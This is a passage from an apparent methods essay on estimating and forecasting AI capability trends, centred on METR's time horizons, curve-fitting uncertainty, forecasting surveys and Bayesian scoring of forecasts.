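METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, avoids the ceiling at 100% by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. For a task that takes a person time *t*, METR's formula amounts to

chance of success / chance of failure = (h / t)^β.

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds on 70% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 71 minutes in this example.

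A research note that METR published in March 2026 describes how it gets these numbers:

1. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each has a length, which is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it or, where there are none, an estimate.
2. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight when METR wrote the note.
3. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so that a large family doesn't dominate.
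4. For the interval, it redraws families at random, then tasks within families, then attempts within tasks, and refits the curve each time.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the models' horizons against their release dates, and converts the slope into a doubling time. This is the first step that uses release dates. Thousands of runs give the line only one point per model, so its sample is as small as that of any other trend fitted to the same number of models.

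The individual points are also uncertain, with METR's intervals often spanning a factor of two in each direction. The horizon lengths apply mainly to software work. In 2025, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which would reduce twelve hours to roughly 7 to 18 minutes. That ratio may have changed since.

### How a few tasks moved Claude Opus 4.6

When METR wrote its March note, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model it had measured, 11 hours 59 minutes. The note recalculates the figure in several defensible ways, without any new runs:

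| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every run at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Dropping them changes most models' time horizons by 5% to 10% but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR traced the fall almost entirely to a handful of research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 does well on this kind of optimisation work generally. If so, Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon partly reflects how many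 such tasks the suite contains.

The shape of the curve explains why better results produce a shorter horizon in the second row of the table. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to limit this effect. METR tried curves that are less affected by such failures, and they lowered the horizon by up to 35%. A version with one β for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

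An error of this size changes the trend much less than it changes the model's own estimate. Going from twelve hours to about seven is 0.7 of a doubling. With a dozen models spread evenly over two years and a doubling time of 89 days, lowering the last model's estimate by that much would lengthen the doubling time to about 92 days. With four models six months apart, the doubling time would lengthen to about 100 days.

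### Where the line starts

A doubling time also depends on which models the line includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published three figures from nearly the same data:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day doubling time. Only 11 models in the table held the record when they came out, and the trend line from 2024 uses fewer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, notes that METR's earlier suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. The recent trend is still faster than the trend for the whole period when later models are included. Poleg's chart, drawn from a later METR file with 26 models, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period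 and about 129 days from 2023.

A recent stretch can look steep by luck, though progress may well have sped up when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. An evaluator who picks the start of the series after seeing the points will tend to find a start that makes the trend look steep. In the invented data, the slope is 0.8 from B to C and 2.1 from C to D, which looks like a sharp acceleration but rests on a difference of three tasks. The evaluator should fix the start in advance, like the other rules for choosing models, and show the slope for at least one other start.

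To test whether the pace changed, the evaluator has to estimate a second slope and usually the date of the change. Four models are too few, because a line through each pair always fits perfectly. Even with many models, the answer depends on the comparison period. Infobae reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration at Anthropic look larger than it was.

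### Errors that all the models share

Regression treats each model's error as independent of the others. But all the models were tested on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks affects every point. If the twenty invented tasks are easier than office work in general, all four models score too high in log-odds, but the slope hardly changes. If the set has too many spreadsheet tasks and developers happened to improve spreadsheet skills that year, the slope is too steep. The points could still lie close to a line, so the regression interval would not reveal the problem.

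The evaluator can allow for this by resampling the tasks, as in the comparison of two models, and fitting a slope to all four models' scores on each resample. Applied to the gained and lost tasks given earlier, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.3 log-odds a year. This interval covers a different error from the regression interval of 0.7 to 2.1, so the evaluator should report both intervals.

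METR's two versions of its task suite show how much a shared error can matter. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on the older suite of 170 tasks and 131 days on the newer suite of 228. On the newer suite, the horizon of one GPT-4 version was 57% lower and that of GPT-5 was 55% higher. The set of models also differed a little, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so a slightly different trend.

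Task lengths are another shared source of error. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact. Most tasks have times from only a few people, who often lacked relevant experience. On problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired to set the times. If every length were too long by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. But Witkin argues that the errors probably grow with length, because expertise saves more time on longer tasks, and that true progress is therefore slower than measured.

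METR replies that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would have little effect on the long-run trend. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019 but less so for the recent trends. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR assumes, then METR has credited the newest models with one doubling too many. Correcting this would lengthen the doubling time from 196 days to about 213 over the almost seven-year period, and from 89 days to about 105 over the last eighteen months. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. One of its staff has raised the same concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

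### Linking models that took different tasks

So far, every model has taken the same tasks. When a series runs for years, some models miss tasks that evaluators added later. An *item response model*, a method from educational testing, puts them all on one scale. In its simplest form,

log-odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the task.

The method estimates all the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Suppose an older model solves 7 of 10 old tasks and 4 of 10 new ones, while a newer model attempts only the new tasks and solves 6. The older model's log-odds of success are 0.85 on the old tasks and −0.41 on the new ones, so the new tasks are harder by about 1.25. Adding this to the newer model's log-odds of 0.41 gives 1.66, or an expected 84% on the old tasks. This puts the newer model ahead of the older one, although its raw score of 6 out of 10 is lower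 than the older model's 7 out of 10 on the old tasks.

This method uses the same idea as an overlap run and has the same weakness. With only one model linking ten tasks to ten others, the gap of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.9. The method works well when many models share many tasks. If every model has taken every task the same number of times, its simple form ranks the models exactly as their totals do, so it would not change the order of A to D.

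In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) applied a more elaborate version to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a person, without assuming the shape of that relationship. Difficulty rises steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both count as a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings. A trend that begins with models in the 2 to 30 minute range exaggerates their early progress.

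Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also shows that repeated runs can add little. If runs of the same task were independent given the task's length, METR's method would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. In the data, 83% were. They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points nearly matched METR's.

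Epoch AI uses item response models to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Combining benchmarks gives more data per model, but the index has no natural unit such as hours.

### Four curves through the same points

Fitting a straight line assumes a shape for the trend. For the invented models, the line misses C by 5 points and the others by less. A curve that levels off at 80% misses C by 8 points, which is still less than two tasks, and the others by no more than 3 points. A curve that bends upwards in log-odds also fits well. For a year after D, the levelling curve predicts 78%, the straight line 90% and the upward curve 95%.

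Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found the same difficulty in METR's much larger data set. He fitted an item response model in which ability changes with release date along one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-shape that levels off. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future milestones:

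| Curve | Half of one-month tasks | 95% interval | Half of 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | – | almost never |

The similar fit is expected, because there are only a dozen or so models from which to determine the shape of the curve. The thousands of runs help estimate how able each model is, but they don't add points to the trend. Each interval in the table is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none of them covers the main uncertainty, which is which curve to use.

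Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early models badly. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly steeper power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and still found little difference between them, though the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. He thinks it is better to base a forecast on the recent models alone.

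Moss also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. He argued that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task.

The replies were stronger here. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to both hard and easy tasks of each length, so the spread in difficulty already affects the result. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as *long* as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks doubtful.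 Such an error would matter little for the pace of progress, because it would shift all the models' horizons together and change Moss's milestone dates by roughly a year or two.

### Whether progress is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's *inflection point*, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, before the last of those models was released.

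The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap overstates the evidence for the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes therefore adds far more to the error than being wrong by a factor of ten about a horizon of a few seconds. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so errors of the same proportion count equally. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they only want to show that a plateau is plausible.

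METR rejected S-curves because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a plateau.

A rough test using later models makes a plateau that began in mid-2025 look very unlikely. This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's newer suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had 214. An inflection between them implies a ceiling of roughly 4 to 7 hours. METR's February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6, as later corrected, was well above that, at about 12 hours. Only the lowest of the recalculated figures, 5 hours 20 minutes, falls clearly inside the range. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned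 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which these results don't test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning ability that developers began adding in late 2024. Under this model, growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes over when an old one slows. The fitted inflection point of the reasoning curve is 6 June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so distinguishing the two forecasts requires results from AI models released after that.

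The evidence since then is limited but points against a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next round of results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on a suite with much longer tasks, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. Because the tasks changed, the new horizons don't simply extend the old trend line. Comparing models from before and after July 2026 on the same tasks would be a firmer test.

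## From the trend to a forecast

The line through models A to D predicts a success rate of 81%, or about 16 of the twenty tasks, for a model released at month 24. Someone deciding whether to hand office work to an agent needs to know more than this success rate, but each further claim depends on an assumption that can't be tested with only four scores.

### Three forecasts and what each assumes

Forecasting the next score on the same frozen test requires assuming only that the trend continues until the release date. Even this forecast is imprecise, since the prediction interval for month 24 runs from 55% to 94%, or 11 to 19 tasks.

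A forecast of success on other office tasks also assumes that gains on the evaluator's twenty tasks carry over to them. The gains may not carry over fully if the evaluator chose tasks that are easy to grade, or if developers trained their models on similar tasks.

Forecasting effects on real work, such as hours saved, also requires assuming that people will give agents the work and that checking the results won't use up the time saved. Whether these assumptions hold depends on more than the model.

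### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The best record of forecasts about computer use comes from a survey that Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered. Most came through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results:

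| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

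The later scores date from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which came partway through the survey. RE-Bench scores use a scale where 0 is the code an agent starts with and 1 is an expert's solution, so they aren't percentages.

These are good forecasts for a year ahead. The last column averages about 81%, which suggests that respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. But the more than one hundred people in each row were all forecasting the same outcome, so the average rests on only five outcomes. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and corrected it after publication.

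Respondents underestimated the OSWorld result by 12.6 points. Part of that gap may come from task revisions, because the result appears to be from OSWorld-Verified. Switching to that version lowered some agents' scores by as much as about 7 points and raised others' by as much as about 8.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents forecast close to 90% because they reasoned that scores climb quickly until a benchmark is nearly solved. Flawed problems are a better explanation for the shortfall, since OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that flawed problems held scores down because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. Some respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks.

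The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined two opposite errors. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement were about 30 points too low. Those made afterwards were about 10 points too high, because people who had seen one surprising result expected too much further improvement. The starting and final scores also came from different evaluators. OpenAI had reported about 24% for o3, while Epoch AI's own best figure for the model was closer to 18.7%.

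Later forecasts had more data. In June 2025, the median forecast of 11 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, almost exactly the actual result. Their combined forecast still gave a 50% chance of a result below 62.9% or above 82.3%, so the median's accuracy was partly luck.

### Grading a prediction after the test has changed

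*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. It gave the score to beat as 38%, from OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, treated August as the deadline and judged that the prediction was accurate but came true about a month late, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September.

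A commenter objected that this score was on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab released that version on 28 July 2025, so *AI 2027* must have meant the original. The commenter put the best score on the original tasks at about 55.6%. The post's author replied that the revision hadn't made the test generally easier, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8 points higher on the new version but Operator scored 7 points lower.

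The choice of scores changes the grade a great deal. *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 27 points in about five months, or 5.4 a month. Each agent in the table reached its score after about six months:

| Scores compared | Start | Reached | Pace against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original at both ends | 38% | 55.6% | 46% slower |
| Original, then Verified | 38% | 62% | 26% slower |
| Verified at both ends | 36% | 62% | 20% slower |
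| Verified, with Agent S3 choosing among ten attempts | 36% | 70% | 5% faster |

Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, because it named the original test, where the best score was 55.6%. But few teams ran new agents on that test after July, so that score may understate what the best agent could have done. Comparing Verified scores at the start and end of the forecast period is a fairer way to measure pace. On that comparison, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, unless the result that used ten attempts is counted.

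Which scores count toward a forecast depends on a rule written beforehand. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a betting market on the survey question, excluded pass@k because the people who set the human baseline couldn't make several attempts and keep one that passed. One trader argued that Agent S3 was allowed because it chooses among its attempts without seeing how they were graded. Traders also disagreed about whether to count scores on OSWorld-Verified, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the survey, at first wanted to settle the question on the original tasks. The market settled in the 70% to 80% band.

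AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The average over the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, is 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had predicted 85%, the group used 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The forum post gave the same model 80% because it counted parallel attempts.

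### A forecast for December, nearly reached in May

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, AI experts, *superforecasters* (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

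On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast, with more than seven months left. The record needed to rise by only another 10% to reach the experts' median.

The experts' median implies a doubling about every 216 days, slower than any of the three trends METR had fitted to its 50% horizons. If 80% horizons grow at the same rates as those trends, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of December on the 196-day trend, 5.8 hours on the 131-day trend and 11 hours on the 89-day trend. The panel therefore seems to have expected growth to slow from the recent pace to the long-run pace or slightly below it. One model's uncertain estimate makes the median look too low, but it doesn't show that the recent pace will last.

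Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record then was under five hours. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

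She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the longest tasks. Of the 19 tasks that take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 65 hours by December if it doubled every 131 days, and about 145 if it doubled every 89 days, so her new figure is reasonable if both the 12-hour estimate and the faster trend hold. If the true horizon was nearer the 7 hours METR got from private tasks alone, the same rates would give about 38 and 85 hours.

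### How much comes from the data

The survey's results support simple extrapolation. Its largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where Epoch AI noticed that many of the forecasters who explained their answers had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. The forecasters had also started from an outdated score, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

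On OSWorld, though, extrapolation would have been less accurate than the respondents' median forecast of 60%. The best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the end of that year. A straight line through those two points reaches just over 40% a year later, and a line in log-odds reaches just over 50%. Some of the more optimistic respondents improved the forecast by drawing, in addition to the data, on their belief that the remaining obstacles were engineering problems that effort would solve.

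Beliefs about AI progress can also mislead forecasters, and a year of results rarely shows whose beliefs are better. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.39).

With more data, an evaluator can test which curve fits best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, so a straight line fitted to their earlier data would have underestimated later progress. Four models are too few for such a check. For the invented example, extrapolation is a sensible starting point for the next release or two, but the choice of curve is mostly a prior belief,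 and the evaluator should state it as one.

### From OSWorld to other people's tasks

A benchmark score can be a poor guide to success on tasks that users write themselves. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people set up a virtual machine, type their own task and watch two unnamed agents attempt it on identical machines. Users then chose the better agent and marked whether each had done the task correctly. The study collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents, all from 2025 or earlier, and turned the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players.

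Several rankings differed from those on OSWorld:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Arena rating | Marked correct by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 60.1% | 1043 | 41.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 41.8% | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 1140 | 52.3% |

CoAct-1, which can both click and write code, led Claude Sonnet 4 by about 19 points on OSWorld-Verified but trailed it by 10 points on users' tasks. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the 10-point deficit falls just short of statistical significance, but its large lead clearly did not carry over to users' tasks. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical tasks but often wrote code when clicking would have worked better. UI-TARS-1.5 also scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld-Verified, but its arena rating was 48 points lower. That gap means users would prefer the Claude model in about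 57% of votes between the two.

Correctness influenced users' votes most, but they sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it understood the request or recovered from a mistake. Their tasks were also vaguer than OSWorld's. An agent that asked one or two questions tended to win more often, but asking earns no credit on OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, to see whether the kind of task mattered. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks like OSWorld's than on the others, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on both sets. They conclude that static benchmarks overstate ability because agents overfit to narrow sets of tasks. The rankings are consistent with overfitting, but an agent can be better at one kind of task without its developer having tuned it to a benchmark.

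The three Claude models in the arena are more informative about progress between generations. Users marked 35.8% of runs correct for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 52.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The maintainers of OSWorld-Verified measured a gain of 5.8 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. The arena's interval for the same change is about −7 to +6 points, so arena users may have seen all of that gain or none of it.

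A forecast of success on similar tasks should have a wider range than the prediction interval for the test, and it needs particular care if the scaffold changes or the agent gains a new tool. A better approach is to have staff write ten or twenty new tasks and run the oldest and newest models on them. If the gain is much smaller on the new tasks, the forecast for other tasks should start from that smaller gain.

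### From tasks to real work

The survey's respondents did worse at forecasting effects outside the tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained the result. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, well below the actual result. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

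Revenue exceeded the forecasts, so real effects don't always lag behind benchmarks. But different measures of usefulness can give conflicting results. AI Futures Project cites a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, and a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made their own coding faster by a median of two times. The two studies covered different tools and people, and self-reports can overstate the gain.

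Experts also disagree about what a given level of measured ability would lead to. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, meant to find where they interpret such measurements differently. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't settle this kind of disagreement. An evaluator who wants to forecast hours saved has to record them, starting with the current model.

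### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose the evaluator thinks a new model's true success rate on a task is either 80% or 50%, and considers the two equally likely. Each success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable under the higher rate, and each failure 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. After seven successes and three failures, the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one rate over the other, is

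1.6⁷ × 0.4³ = 1.7.

To update, the evaluator multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Even odds become 1.7 to 1, so the probability that the true rate is 80% rises from 50% to 63%. Other results out of ten give:

| Successes in 10 runs | Likelihood ratio, 80% against 50% | Probability of 80%, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 8 | 6.9 | 87% |
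| 9 | 27 | 96% |

Seven successes are weak evidence for a rate of 80% over 50%, even though they sound much closer to 80%, because either rate produces them fairly often. A rate of 70% fits the result better than both, so an evaluator who considers only those two leaves out the best explanation.

Now suppose the model succeeds in seven of ten runs on each of five tasks. The ratio is 1.7 to the fifth power, or about 15 using the unrounded value, which turns even odds into a 94% probability that the true rate is 80%. This calculation assumes that the true rate is either 80% on all five tasks or 50% on all five, and that, given the rate, all runs are independent. If the five tasks were so similar that they provided only as much information as two independent ones, the ratio would be about 3 and the probability 75%.

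The starting odds matter most when there is little evidence. A sceptic who begins at 20% reaches 30% after one task and 79% after five. An optimist who begins at 80% reaches 87% after one task and 98% after five. The gap between them narrows from 60 points to 19 after five tasks, but only if both accept the same assumption of independence.

### Writing the forecast down

The evaluator should write the forecast before the next model comes out, with enough detail that someone else could grade it. In the invented example, the evaluator would specify the frozen version of the twenty tasks, the scaffold, the limit of 100 steps and one run per task. The evaluator would also specify that the forecast is for the next release in the developer's mid-priced line, expected at month 24.

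The forecast should give a probability for every possible score. A single number such as 81% can't be graded fairly, because almost any result will miss it. For month 24, the straight line predicts 81%, the curve that levels off at 80% predicts 75%, and the upward curve predicts 86%. The evaluator has little reason to prefer one, so each gets a weight of 30%. The evaluator divides the remaining 10% equally among the five bands below to cover whatever the curves leave out, such as a weak release. Around each curve, the evaluator allows for uncertainty in the fit and for about 0.3 log-odds of luck in single runs, because the four points probably lie closer to the line than they should.

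| Tasks solved, of 20 | Levelling off | Straight line | Upward curve | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | 5% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 12 or 13 | 18% | 6% | 1% | 10% |
| 14 or 15 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 25% |
| 16 or 17 | 33% | 52% | 51% | 43% |
| 18 to 20 | 3% | 14% | 37% | 18% |

If the evaluator knows that a grader rejects correct work, the curves need a lower ceiling, and the same applies to public benchmarks. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* sets its threshold at 95%, although about 10% of OSWorld's tasks may contain serious errors. If most of those errors cause correct work to be marked wrong, no agent can reach the threshold by doing the tasks correctly until the maintainers repair them.

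The market cancels all bets if the maintainers substantially change or discontinue the benchmark. This is fair to traders but can bias the record of forecasts. Maintainers tend to replace a test once models do well on it, so forecasts of fast progress are the most likely to be cancelled. An evaluator with a frozen copy can avoid this bias by promising to run the next model on it whatever happens to the public version. If running the frozen copy might become impossible, the forecast should include the probability that no score will exist.

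The written forecast should also state the rule for updating it. One workable rule is to multiply each curve's weight by the probability it gave to the band that occurred, then rescale the weights to sum to 100%. Suppose the next release, model E, solves 13 tasks, and the probability of that band was 18% under the levelling-off curve, 6% under the straight line and 1% under the upward curve. Setting the reserve aside, their weights move from a third each to 72%, 24% and 4%. The average forecast for month 30 falls from 87% to 81%. Refitting the curves with E's score would lower it further.

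Without a rule, forecasters can easily change several things at once. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's new task suite, newly tested models and the authors' revised judgements. Recalculating the forecast after each change shows how much of the movement comes from new models and how much from a different test.

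A rule for one forecast shouldn't automatically apply to another. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged that AI systems were reaching her milestones for the year 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't raise her probabilities for full automation of AI research to match, partly because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. AI systems were well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in organising events.

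Finally, the evaluator scores the forecast. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the band that occurred, and lower is better. The forecast gave 10% to the band of 12 or 13 tasks, which included Model E's result of 13, for a score of 2.3. Giving each of the five bands 20% would have scored 1.6, so this time the careful forecast did worse than an even spread. A forecaster who was sure of the straight-line trend and gave that band only 2% would have scored 3.9.

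Outcomes given a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten, so one bad score doesn't discredit the method. At two releases a year, the evaluator would need many years to learn whether such forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasting each task separately is a faster check because it gives twenty outcomes per model, though they aren't fully independent. If the evaluator gave the 20 tasks an average probability of 70% and the next model solves about 14, the overall level was about right. Comparing results on the tasks rated at 90% and at 40% then shows whether the evaluator can tell which tasks the model will solve.
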